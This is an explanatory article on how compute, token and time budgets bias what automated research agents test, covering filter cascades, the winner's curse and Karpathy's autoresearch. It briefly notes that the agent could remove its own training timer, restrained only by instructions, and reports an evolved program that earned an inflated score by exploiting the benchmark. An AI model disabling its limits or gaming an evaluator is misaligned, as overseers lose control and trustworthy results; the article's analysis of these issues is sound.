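# How compute and token budgets shape what automated research agents investigate

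## What a research agent does and where its budget goes

An automated research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, tests them with experiments and decides what to try next. Most such agents combine a large language model with a code editor, a literature search and processors for running programs. They work mainly on machine learning, where an experiment is a program whose result is a number, though some simulate materials or run studies on paid volunteers. AutoML (automated machine learning) is an older, related approach that automates the search for model designs, settings or training procedures, with or without a language model.

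Language models can propose hypotheses with much less compute than it takes to test them. In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that wrote about 5,000 research ideas, tested about 1,100 of them and ended with 21 that beat the published methods it started from. This took 20,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor, the chip that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning). They estimate that testing every idea would have taken more than 100,000. The system left about 3,900 ideas untested, and a different budget might have left out different ones. The worry for anyone who sets such a budget or relies on the results is that whole kinds of good idea will be left out in run after run because they need too much compute or take too long to show their value.

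### One hypothesis through the cycle

T-Detect, one of DeepScientist's 21 successes, is an example of how the cycle works. The task was to tell AI-written text from human text, starting from a detector published in 2024.

The cycle began with a proposal, which consisted of a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. A language model read a store of papers, code and earlier results, looked for weaknesses in the existing detector and wrote hypotheses about how to fix them. For T-Detect, it proposed rebuilding the detector's core statistic on the t-distribution, a heavy-tailed bell curve that is less distorted by outliers.

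Then came a filter, a step that rejects proposals before a more expensive step. A language model scored each new hypothesis from 0 to 100 on utility (v_u), quality (v_q) and exploration value (v_e), and the system tested whichever had the highest weighted sum:

w_u·v_u + w_q·v_q + κ·v_e

A larger κ favours unfamiliar ideas over safe ones. The sum has no separate term for what the test will cost.

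A coding agent next copied the existing detector's code, made the change and ran the experiment. DeepScientist then reran the main script, because about half of all first attempts had stopped early when the coding agent hit its internal time limits. T-Detect beat the baseline, so further agents ran follow-up experiments and wrote a paper. DeepScientist also added the result to the store, and within two weeks it had developed two better detectors based on T-Detect.

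Other agents follow the same cycle under tighter rules. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent redesigned an image-recognition model over about ten weeks, making one change at a time. It kept each change that improved the result as the new baseline and reverted the others. Before submitting each job, the agent had to check the change against its compute budget, so the budget could alter a hypothesis before the agent tested it.

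### The kinds of system

In classical AutoML, as Safdar and Saadeldin describe it, a fixed algorithm searches a space that people defined in advance, such as a list of learning rates and layer sizes. The algorithm can't try anything outside that space, however large the budget.

Program search with a language model loosens this. The model rewrites a piece of code, an automatic evaluator scores it, and the model then rewrites the versions that score well. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) reports that evaluating one of AlphaEvolve's candidate programs can take on the order of 100 compute-hours, and that a first evaluation that uses less compute removes weak candidates before the full evaluation.

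Tree-search agents for machine learning apply a similar idea to whole experiments. Each node is a working solution, and the agent chooses which node to debug, refine or abandon. *MLExpert* (2026) lists MLEvolve and MARS among the agents that use tree- or graph-based search, alongside AIDE and MLE-STAR, which repeatedly refine candidate solutions.

End-to-end AI scientists also choose the research question and write the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, discards those too close to existing literature and then runs four stages of tree search. Each experiment can run for at most an hour. The first two stages, which build a prototype and tune its settings, end when they reach a stated result. The last two, which carry out the main research agenda and its follow-ups, end when the compute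 runs out. A tight budget therefore leaves less compute for the main experiments, because the preparatory stages run first.

### What each step spends

Proposing, filtering, writing code and reading results mostly use tokens, the word fragments that language model vendors bill for. Running an experiment uses GPU-hours or other processor time and counts against any limit on the number of experiments. Every step takes clock time. Experiments outside a computer add other costs. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) used 25 human participants per experiment at about $0.80 each, or about $20 before model charges.

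The largest of these costs differs between projects. In *MatHarness* (2026), an agent for materials science, quantum-mechanical simulations took about 970 GPU-hours and cost far more than the language model, although nobody kept a full count of tokens. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*, a 2026 case study of a statistics project, recorded 203.3 million tokens over 1,625 model calls, while the experiments in the project's second and final iteration needed only 78.7 seconds of processor time. A token limit would hardly have constrained the materials project, and the same is true of a GPU limit for the statistics project.

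The split between model calls and GPUs also depends on the agent. *NanoResearch* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI scientists on a common set of topics. An earlier version of The AI Scientist spent an average of $3.75 per topic on model calls and $2.29 on GPUs, while the paper's own system spent $0.65 and $3.51 in its first round. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), where agents tried to rebuild published AI tools for biology, the two costs were almost equal, at $10.32 and $10.74 per attempt.

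A research agent can spend clock time on deliberation as well as computation. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), the researcher agent spent 25.6 of the 62.2 hours across all runs reading, editing and planning.

A total budget, which limits everything one search may use, can pool these resources or separate them. In *RSIGym* (2026), generating data, training models and evaluating them all draw on one budget, and a training run stops midway if the money runs out. *TasteVal* (2026) instead sets separate limits of 40 GPU-hours and 120 hours of clock time on a single GPU. The GPU can be busy for only a third of the available time, so an agent has time to think at length between experiments but cannot run many long ones. Many systems also have a per-experiment cap, which limits what a single experiment may use. In The AI Scientist, this cap is one hour.

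### The search paths within reach

Akhbari gives a compact way to state what a total budget rules out. A search path, or trajectory, τ, is the full record of one run: every action the system took and what came back. Its cost κ(τ) is the sum of the costs of its actions. For a given system and task, the paths reachable under budget B are

T_B = {τ : κ(τ) ≤ B and P(τ) > 0}

where P(τ) is the probability that the system produces that path. A path can fall outside the set because it costs too much, or because the system would never take it at any price. More money helps only with paths that cost too much.

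The order of experiments also affects which paths are reachable. Suppose B is 40 GPU-hours and testing a good hypothesis takes 25. The agent can run that test first, but if it starts with 20 experiments of one GPU-hour each, it will have only 20 GPU-hours left, too few for the test.

T_B doesn't distinguish likely paths from unlikely ones, though, so a path with one chance in a billion still counts as reachable. To see what a budget does in practice, one has to look at how likely each path is.

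### Five chances multiplied together

For an agent to find a good hypothesis, five things must happen in turn. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(found) = P(proposed) × P(kept by the filters) × P(affordable) × P(selected) × P(recognised)

"Affordable" means that some version of the test fits within both the per-experiment cap and the remaining budget. "Recognised" means that the test, once run, shows that the hypothesis is good.

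Budgets can affect which ideas a research agent has the chance to propose, which pass filtering, which it can afford to test, and which it selects. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) asked six models to devise experiments from recent papers but left out papers that needed large training runs, so the models never saw the questions those papers raise. *CodeScientist* (2025) generated about 2,000 ideas and, to save money, showed a human expert only a sample, from which the expert picked 50. What an agent can afford to test depends on who is paying, and *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes validating ideas at large scale as often infeasible for academic laboratories. DeepScientist passed over most of its 5,000 ideas at the selection stage.

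Recognizing a good idea is a step that is easy to overlook. When experts examined 300 of DeepScientist's failed trials, they found that coding errors had ended about 60% of them before they could show whether the idea was right. If good ideas were as prone to coding errors as bad ones, a good idea that reached testing had only about a 40% chance of a fair trial.

An agent might have 40 GPU-hours in total, a cap of 4 hours per experiment, and two hypotheses that would improve a model by the same amount. The fast one shows its benefit after half an hour of training, the slow one only after 20 hours. The probabilities are illustrative.

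| Step | Fast | Slow | Why the slow one does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 0.5 | 0.5 | No difference assumed |
| Kept by the filters | 0.8 | 0.5 | A filter marks it down as hard to test |
| Affordable | 1.0 | 0.4 | Four hours often no longer remain |
| Selected | 0.6 | 0.3 | Several quick tests compete for the same hours |
| Recognised | 0.8 | 0.2 | The cap usually ends the run before the benefit appears |
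| **Found** | **0.192** | **0.006** | |

In a single run, the agent has a 19% chance of finding the fast hypothesis and a 0.6% chance of finding the slow one. This is a 32-fold gap between two ideas of equal merit, though the largest difference at any single step is fourfold. Over ten independent runs, the agent would have about an 88% chance of finding the fast hypothesis at least once, and about a 6% chance of finding the slow one.

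Raising the cap to 20 hours, so that a test of the slow hypothesis can run to the end, may not help. The hypothesis's chance of recognition might climb from 0.2 to 0.8, but the agent will have 20 hours left in its budget less often than it has 4. If the chance of having enough time left falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the product is still 0.006.

### Blind spots and sensible economy

An agent can still be right to skip a hypothesis that is slow to test. A test is worth running only if its expected value exceeds its cost, including the value of whatever else the same money could have tested.

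Suppose a success is worth $1,000 and a GPU-hour costs $2, the price Xu and colleagues used. A full 20-hour test then costs $40. If the hypothesis has a 3% chance of being right, the test has an expected value of $30 and the agent should skip it. At 5% the expected value is $50, and the test is worth running unless another offers a better return. That is $2.50 per GPU-hour, which a half-hour test beats if its chance of success is above 0.125%. An agent with a long queue of quick ideas at 1% each is therefore right to run those first. It makes a mistake if it keeps running quick tests because they are cheap when only minor variants with a 0.1% chance each are left.

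Given this definition of merit, *budget-induced selection bias* is a systematic difference, caused by the budget, between the hypotheses an agent tests and those that merited testing. "Systematic" means that the difference recurs across runs and follows some trait, such as how long a benefit takes to appear, so missing one good idea once doesn't count. "Caused by the budget" means that the difference changes when only the budget changes. A *blind spot* is a class of worthwhile hypotheses that the system has almost no chance of testing or recognising under its budget. In terms of the product, P(found) is below some small threshold, say 1%, for every member of the class. A blind spot can also have causes other than the budget. If the model never proposes a certain kind of idea, the first factor is close to zero and a bigger budget won't fix that.

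It is hard to tell whether a real system skips a topic to save resources or because it has a blind spot. Weng and colleagues consider DeepScientist impractical for expensive work such as training large models from scratch or synthesising drugs. The system used roughly 950 GPU-hours per success, so a field whose experiments need a hundred times more GPU time would require about 95,000 at the same success rate. In many fields, it is sensible not to use that much compute.

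Their evidence on the ideas the system left untested is more ambiguous. When they tested 100 randomly chosen ideas per task, the success rate was effectively zero, compared with roughly 1 to 3% for the ideas the system had selected. That suggests most of the untested ideas weren't worth testing. But even if all 300 random tests failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. Among 3,900 untested ideas, that would be 39 successes, nearly twice as many as the system found.

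## Choosing what the budget counts and how long each experiment may run

Anyone who sets a budget for a research agent must first choose what to count, and the budget won't limit the agent's use of anything else. PrimeScientist and CostAda, two systems for dividing up a research budget, count tokens but not the compute that experiments use. Under a budget like theirs, one 20-hour training run uses fewer tokens than twenty one-hour runs, because the agent writes one program and reads one result instead of twenty. Such a budget doesn't discourage long runs and may even encourage them. If the budget counts only GPU-hours, the agent has a reason to avoid long runs, since each one reduces what is left. But it can write and rank thousands of proposals without using any of its budget.

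Choosing between clock time and GPU-hours can also change which of two searches counts as more efficient. Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) lets an agent improve a small language model through five-minute training runs, and hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026) describes running it on a cluster. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of the latter pointed out that 16 GPUs had matched the result of one GPU in an eighth of the time, so the cluster used twice as many GPU-hours.

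If each experiment is limited by clock time, the best configuration depends on the hardware. A chip that is twice as fast fits twice as much training into five minutes, so a large model that is behind a smaller one at the five-minute mark on a slow chip may be ahead on a fast one. A limit on training steps would remove this dependence, but a change that doubled the time per step would then carry no penalty.

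A time limit rewards speed, sometimes more than anything else. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that agents improved three training recipes with fixed compute budgets by 0.81%, 4.59% and 38.7%. The largest gain came mainly from fitting more training text into the same budget. This helps anyone who trains under that limit, but most of the gain would disappear if the limit were on the amount of text.

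### Per-experiment caps and total budgets

Under a total time budget, testing one hypothesis leaves less time for the others. The agent can still run an hour-long test if it judges that test to be worth giving up twelve five-minute ones. A five-minute cap on each experiment rules out the hour-long test, however useful it would be.

Suppose an agent has eight hours and a list of 96 possible changes to a model. Twelve of the changes help within five minutes, one helps only after twenty minutes, and the rest do nothing. The agent picks changes at random and measures their effects without error.

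| Plan | Quick changes found, on average | Chance of finding the slow change |
|---|---|---|
| 96 runs of five minutes | 12 | 0% |
| 8 runs of one hour | 1 | 8.3% |
| 48 runs of five minutes and 4 of one hour | 6.5 | 4.2% |

The short runs are the better choice unless the slow change is worth more than 132 times as much as a quick one. But if the agent gets another eight hours, more five-minute runs on this list will find nothing, while eight one-hour runs still have an 8.3% chance of finding the slow change. An agent limited only by a total budget could then switch to longer runs, but an agent with a five-minute cap on each run can't, however much its total budget increases.

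Raising the cap to just over twenty minutes wouldn't help much either, because the benefit would have only just begun to appear. The cap is also worse than leaving the slow change untested, because the agent tests it, sees no improvement, and records a failure that may discourage it from trying related ideas.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since the ranking of candidates can change with training length. A commenter in the same Hacker News discussion gave the example of a numerical format that a short run would favour because it speeds up the first five minutes of training, even though it limits how good the model can eventually become.

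### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026. It has three main files. *prepare.py* contains the data preparation, evaluation and fixed constants, and the agent may not change it. The agent may edit anything in *train.py*, which contains the model and training procedure in about 630 lines of code. A person writes *program.md*, which contains instructions in plain English.

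The agent edits *train.py*, trains the model for 300 seconds and reads one number, the validation bits per byte. This is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it didn't train on, so lower is better. The agent saves the change and builds on it if the number has improved, and otherwise restores the previous version. When a run crashes, the agent fixes easy bugs and gives up on deeper ones.

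Karpathy gives two reasons for the fixed five-minute limit. It makes experiments directly comparable, even when the agent changes the model's size, and it leads the search to the best model the user's own hardware can produce in that time. He acknowledges that people with different hardware can't compare their results. The limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night. It excludes startup and compilation, so a change that takes longer to compile isn't penalised.

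Autoresearch has a per-experiment cap but no total budget, because the instructions tell the agent to keep going indefinitely. The cap depends on the agent's cooperation. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a set of notes on the code, points out that the timer that stops training is in the file the agent edits, and only the instructions prevent the agent from removing it.

Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the log of an early session in which the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. The first was to halve the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, so that more updates fit into five minutes. The agent also adjusted several learning rates, added a layer without changing the model's width, and shortened the stretch of earlier text that some layers can use. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by simonpure noticed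 that the last change the agent kept was to replace the random seed 42 with 137. A random seed sets the arbitrary starting values of a run, so this improvement was luck.

### Did the improvements carry over to larger models?

Karpathy reported that the agent tried roughly 700 changes to a 12-layer model over about two days and kept about 20. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which relays his post, the gains added up and also appeared in a 24-layer model. Together, the changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy later wrote in the discussion of hopechong's post that a second round had cut the training time to 1.65 hours.

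This is good evidence that changes found on a small model can help a larger one. It also partly answers the worry that hundreds of experiments on the same validation text will produce changes that help only on that text, because the agent wasn't optimising the time to reach GPT-2's level. Still, the 11% is for all the changes together, so some may contribute nothing. The larger model was also still fairly small, as Kahn noted in *The Karpathy Loop* (2026). Even at the original scale, adlrocha reports in *Auto-research*, some gains from one session didn't replicate in the next. He quotes Karpathy's comment that "these things are fragile."

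The result is less informative about useful changes the agent missed, because Karpathy reported carrying over only the changes it had kept. Some of the roughly 680 changes it rejected might have helped the 24-layer model, but his test couldn't detect them.

### The comparison with classical tuning

The most common objection to autoresearch was that it reinvents hyperparameter optimisation, the automated tuning of settings like learning rates and batch sizes. Karpathy replied in simonpure's thread that the agent can rewrite any code and can approach a good value step by step instead of sweeping a grid. But he conceded that many of its changes tuned existing settings, and that the models seemed "cagy" and "scared" when given open-ended problems.

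In the second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another project on fast training, and it added new components to the model, some of which helped. He credited the change in instructions and didn't mention a longer time limit, so the limit was probably not the main reason for the narrow search. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) also disputes the objection, based on an analysis of 10,000 experiments.

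Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* They gave nine search methods the same task, with five-minute trials, 24 hours of training time and three repetitions of each search. Most methods could change only 14 settings from Karpathy's code, within ranges people had chosen, but one agent could edit the code freely.

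Two of the classical methods were TPE, which learns which settings are common in good trials, and CMA-ES, which samples settings from a probability distribution and shifts it towards the better results. The researchers also built a hybrid called Centaur, in which CMA-ES runs the search and a language model can override it on 30% of trials. All methods started from a score of about 0.991.

| Method | May change | Best score (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory |
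|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

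Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing code narrows the gap to the classical methods but doesn't close it. That seems fair for the smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, since the classical methods reached a similar score about four times faster. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap to TPE is 0.0002, which is about a tenth of the standard error of the difference (three repetitions each), so the two are indistinguishable. The study covers one task and models from early 2026.

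The agent in the bottom row barely improved on the starting point. It almost never ran out of memory, but it settled early into a narrow region and varied its settings about an eighth as much as random search did. Every method had the same budget, so the budget alone can't explain why this agent searched so narrowly.

Measuring the budget in hours rather than trials also affected the comparison. The researchers did not count the time the language models took to respond, so deliberation used none of the budget. Crashes used little of it, because a trial that ran out of memory failed within 30 seconds. Random search therefore ran 568 trials, of which about 250 worked, while TPE ran 317, of which about 282 worked. If the limit had been 300 trials instead of 24 hours, the same failure rates would have left random search with about 132 working trials and TPE with about 267.

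The study leaves open which method is better at finding changes that need longer training, because all nine worked under the five-minute cap.

### Why many short runs favour lucky results

Runs of the same program with different random seeds rarely give exactly the same score. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), a standard small language model had a validation loss of 2.6234 with one seed and 2.6144 with another. The paper's new design beat the standard one by 0.0047 with the first seed, lost by 0.0011 with the second and won by 0.0064 with a third. An agent that ran each design once could have concluded that either was better.

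Picking the best of many such results makes the problem worse. If N candidates are equally good, with true value μ, and each score includes random noise with standard deviation s, the expected best score is

E[best] = μ + s·c_N

where c_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.0 for 4 candidates, 1.4 for 8, 1.8 for 16 and 2.5 for 100. The best of 100 useless changes will therefore look better than it is by about 2.5s. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. In the eight-hour example, the 96 short runs would inflate the best score by about 2.5s and the 8 long runs by about 1.4s, if the noise per run were the same.

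Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Endedness Bench*, examined logs from research agents trying to beat a speed record for training a small language model. Rerunning the same configuration changed the loss by more than most of the agents' changes did, so only 16% of the results that the agents read as improvements really beat the best result so far. The agents spent much of their later budget pursuing improvements that weren't real, which were the basis for 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%).

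A lucky score also makes later improvements harder to detect. Suppose the current best score is 2.5s better than the program's true average, and the agent then makes a change that improves that average by s. The new run beats the recorded score only if it is lucky by at least another 1.5s, which happens about 7% of the time. Against an accurately measured baseline, the same change would score better 84% of the time. A keep-or-revert rule can therefore miss small real improvements, and is more likely to the longer the agent runs without remeasuring its baseline.

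Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible effect lock-in. They studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions the loop had never used. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Their evidence for lock-in is weaker. In later steps, measured gains exceeded real gains by less than a model without lock-in predicted, which is consistent with lock-in, but drawing fresh questions each round didn't improve the final result in the one setting where they tried it.

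### More candidates or more repeats

An agent can reduce the noise by running each candidate several times. With r runs per candidate, the noise in the average falls to s/√r, but the agent can test only a fraction 1/r as many candidates. Which matters more depends on how much the candidates really differ. If their true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation d, the formula that Hu and Tang use implies that the winner will be better than the average candidate by

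c_N · d² / √(d² + s²/r)

This is how 96 runs work out when the noise equals the real differences (s = d) and when it is three times as large (s = 3d), with gains in units of d:

| Use of 96 runs | Real gain, s = d | Real gain, s = 3d | Apparent gain, s = 3d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 candidates, 1 run each | 1.8 | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| 48 candidates, 2 runs each | 1.8 | 1.0 | 5.2 |
| 16 candidates, 6 runs each | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
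| 8 candidates, 12 runs each | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Testing many candidates once each works about as well as any alternative when the noise is modest. When the noise is large, running 16 candidates six times each produces a real gain about 40% higher than running 96 candidates once each, even though the winner's measured gain is much smaller.

In many searches, gains shrink as the search continues. *Rehearse* (2026) reports that in one collection of agent logs, the average gain from a successful change fell from 3.6% in the first two iterations to 0.3% from the sixth onwards. An agent that starts by running each experiment once should probably repeat more experiments as the gains shrink.

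Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't remove the luck of whether an idea was coded well or badly. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had language models write many separate programs for each of a set of ideas about classifying tabular data. They then compared the program that had scored best with fresh programs for the same idea. The selected program was more accurate by 0.38 percentage points in one setup and 0.45 in another, so part of the idea's apparent advantage came from how it was coded, though on the median task the difference was only 0.02 to 0.03 points.

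They also give a rule for dividing the repeats. To estimate how good an idea is, the best number of seeds per program is

K* = (σ_R / σ_M) · √(c_M / c_R)

where σ_R is the variation between seeds, σ_M the variation between programs, c_R the cost of a training run and c_M the cost of writing a program. If the two variations are equal and writing a program costs four times as much as running it, each program should run twice. In their experiments one seed per program was best, because most programs scored the same on all three seeds they tried. Language model training is often noisier, which would favour more seeds.

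Repeating only the best candidates uses less compute than repeating all of them. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first runs an unchanged baseline on several seeds to measure the noise. It then runs each new candidate once, repeats the best one on new seeds, and accepts it only if the new average beats the baseline by at least twice the measured noise.

Retesting finalists on fresh seeds can change the outcome of a search. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), the best candidate from CMA-ES scored 0.707 and the best from random search scored 0.610, each averaged over three seeds per task. On ten fresh seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower and all three random-search finalists scored higher, which put random search ahead, 0.632 to 0.596. The winner's curse can explain the lower scores but not the higher ones, and the paper suggests that the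 new set of seeds may have contributed.

Rerunning the winners corrects the reported score, but it can't rescue a good candidate that was unlucky in its only run.

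## Putting cheap filters before expensive steps

A research agent can also run fewer experiments by rejecting weak proposals first. Many systems use a cascade, a series of filters in which each one handles only the proposals that passed the one before. *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (2026) describes a simple cascade for programs written by a language model, which often crash. The system runs quick checks on each program's text, then checks its syntax and imports, and uses a GPU only if the program passes.

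### The cheapest order

Suppose filter i costs c_i per proposal and passes a fraction p_i of proposals, whatever the other filters decide. The expected cost of filtering one proposal is

E[C] = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …

Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove that this cost is lowest when the filters run in increasing order of

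c / (1 − p)

The cheapest order runs filters from lowest to highest cost per rejected proposal, which is a filter's cost divided by its rejection rate. To prove this, compare two neighbouring filters, A and B, where c is a filter's cost per proposal and p is the fraction of proposals it passes. Running A and then B costs c_A + p_A·c_B, and the reverse order costs c_B + p_B·c_A. The first is no larger than the second exactly when c_A/(1 − p_A) ≤ c_B/(1 − p_B). The same proposals reach the later filters either way, so swapping a pair that breaks the rule always saves money, and repeated swaps lead to the cheapest order.

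Suppose an agent has 1,000 proposals and each experiment costs $20. Filter A costs $0.01 per proposal and rejects 50%. Filter B costs $0.50 per proposal and rejects 60%.

| Order | First filter | Second filter | Filtering cost | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1,000 × $0.01 = $10 | 500 × $0.50 = $250 | $260 | 200 |
| B, then A | 1,000 × $0.50 = $500 | 400 × $0.01 = $4 | $504 | 200 |

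Filter A costs $0.02 per rejection and filter B about $0.83, so A should go first. The 200 experiments cost $4,000 in either order, while testing all 1,000 proposals would cost $20,000. Using the filters therefore saves far more than putting them in the right order. A filter saves money as long as its cost per rejection is less than the cost of the steps a rejected proposal skips.

Running the strictest filter first would be a mistake here, because it would put B before A. Running the cheapest first works here but can fail elsewhere. For example, a filter that costs $0.10 and rejects only 5% costs $2 per rejection, so it belongs after B. Paranjape and colleagues simulated 500 random sets of 50 filters and found that cheapest-first consistently cost somewhat more than necessary, while strictest-first was occasionally extremely expensive.

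The rule is much older than research agents. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) describes its use in database queries and a similar method for finding faulty components by testing them one at a time. It describes the problem as solved only when the exact costs and pass rates are known. *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026) likewise identifies estimating the pass rates as the hard part.

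Pass rates are especially hard to predict when the filter is a question put to a language model. *Larch* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to predict which filters each document would pass, and reordered the filters for each one accordingly. This approach used 6 to 30% fewer tokens than two existing methods that estimate one pass rate per filter from a sample.

A research agent could run every filter on a small sample of proposals to estimate roughly how many each one passes and how much the filters overlap. If filter B rejects mostly the same proposals as filter A, it might reject only 20% of those that A passes. Running B second would then cost $2.50 per rejection instead of $0.83, still well below the $20 cost of an experiment.

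### When the order changes what the agent tests

If each filter has a fixed threshold and always returns the same result for the same proposal, the order of the filters affects only how much of the budget they use. A proposal survives if it passes every filter, regardless of their order.

This is no longer true when each filter keeps a fixed number of proposals. Suppose the first filter keeps two of these four and the second keeps one.

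| Proposal | Feasibility score | Potential gain score |
|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 2 |
| X | 7 | 5 |
| Y | 5 | 8 |
| Z | 2 | 9 |

If the feasibility filter goes first, it keeps W and X, and the gain filter then picks X. If the gain filter goes first, it keeps Y and Z, and the feasibility filter then picks Y. An agent that always checks feasibility first will therefore tend to test safer ideas. If both filters instead used a threshold of 5, X and Y would survive in either order.

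*RLDISCOVER* (2026), a system that searches for reinforcement learning algorithms, tests every new program for 50,000 training steps and uses a quota to limit how many go on to a 200,000-step test. The best program in each round advances while the quota lasts, even if it misses the usual standard. A program's chance of getting the longer test therefore depends partly on the other programs in its round and how much of the quota is left.

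Order also matters when a filter's decisions depend on earlier proposals, as when a duplicate check rejects anything too similar to a proposal it has already seen. Suppose an agent writes a vague version of a good idea and later a precise one. If the duplicate check runs before a check for missing details, it records the vague version, which the second check then rejects. The duplicate check later rejects the precise version as too similar, so the idea is lost. If the check for details runs first, it rejects the vague version before the duplicate check can record it, and the precise version passes both checks.

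*Scaling Science* (2026) predicts a broader effect of this kind, in which the biases of early evaluators grow over time because those biases influence which candidates the system explores next. The paper argues this from how such systems work and does not measure the effect.

Finally, when the budget is too small to test every survivor, the order of the filters affects how many get tested. With $2,260 in total, an agent that runs A first has $2,000 left after filtering and can test 100 of the 200 survivors. If it runs B first, it can test only 87. Which survivors go untested depends on the order of the experiments. If the agent runs the least expensive experiments first, it won't reach the most expensive ones.

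### How losses multiply

If two filters each keep 80% of good proposals and their errors are independent, together they keep 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If each keeps only 40% of some class of good proposals, such as those that use an unfamiliar method, together they keep 16% of that class. Proposals in that class are half as likely as good proposals overall to pass one filter, a quarter as likely to pass two, and an eighth as likely to pass three.

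The cascade makes the search much more productive overall, but it is less likely than random selection to test an unfamiliar good idea. In the earlier example, the filters and 200 experiments cost $4,260. Without filters, the same money would pay for 213 experiments on randomly chosen proposals, so every good proposal would have a 21% chance of being tested. With the cascade, the chance is 64% for ordinary good ideas and 16% for unfamiliar ones.

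The errors of two filters are often not independent. If both have retention rate r and the correlation between their decisions on good proposals is ρ, they jointly keep

r² + ρ·r(1 − r)

| Errors on good proposals | Each keeps 80% | Each keeps 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 80% | 40% |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 72% | 28% |
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 64% | 16% |
| Overlapping as little as possible | 60% | 0% |

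Two prompts to the same language model may well share many errors. The second prompt then rejects few good ideas that the first accepted, but if the model also repeats its mistakes about bad ideas, the second prompt catches few that the first missed. In the bottom row, the filters have opposite biases. If one rejects ambitious proposals and the other rejects modest ones, very few proposals pass both.

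An average retention rate can hide the loss of unfamiliar ideas. Suppose one good idea in six is unfamiliar, and a filter keeps 88% of familiar good ideas but only 40% of unfamiliar ones. It keeps 80% of good ideas overall. After two such filters, with independent errors within each group, 67% of good ideas remain, slightly more than the 64% expected from the average alone. But unfamiliar ideas have fallen from 17% of the original good ideas to 4% of the remaining ones.

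### Cascades in working systems

AlphaEvolve's full evaluations can take far longer than those of its predecessor, FunSearch, which needed tests that took at most 20 minutes on one processor, so rejecting bad programs early saves more compute. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes how users can supply sets of test cases of increasing difficulty. Each new program first runs on a small scale, which exposes faulty code, and moves to the next set only if its results on all earlier sets are promising enough. The system can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, and discard programs that fail.

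Novikov and colleagues used this cascade in the search that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. AlphaEvolve developed the search program for this work through 15 mutations. If rejected programs leave no descendants, a filter's losses compound across generations as well as across stages. With a 90% chance of passing at each generation, a particular chain of 15 programs would survive only 21% of the time. The real loss could be smaller, because the search may reach a similar program by another route.

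A cascade can also fail by letting bad candidates through. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for rules that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to delete. Their system checks each program's syntax, scores it on a small part of a benchmark, and runs a larger test if the score is above a threshold. One program deleted nothing and received an artificially high score, because a model with its full memory does better. The researchers then tightened an earlier check so that such a program counts as invalid and gets no score. A check like this takes little compute and should reject few good programs, since it only enforces the rules of the task.

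*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers on AI in its first public deployment. The system considers only ideas that need no human annotation and fit a fixed compute budget. One agent then criticises candidate directions to remove weak ones early, and another accepts, rejects or returns each full proposal. After the main experiments, the system checks whether the results justify more analysis. If they don't, it can still write up the negative result.

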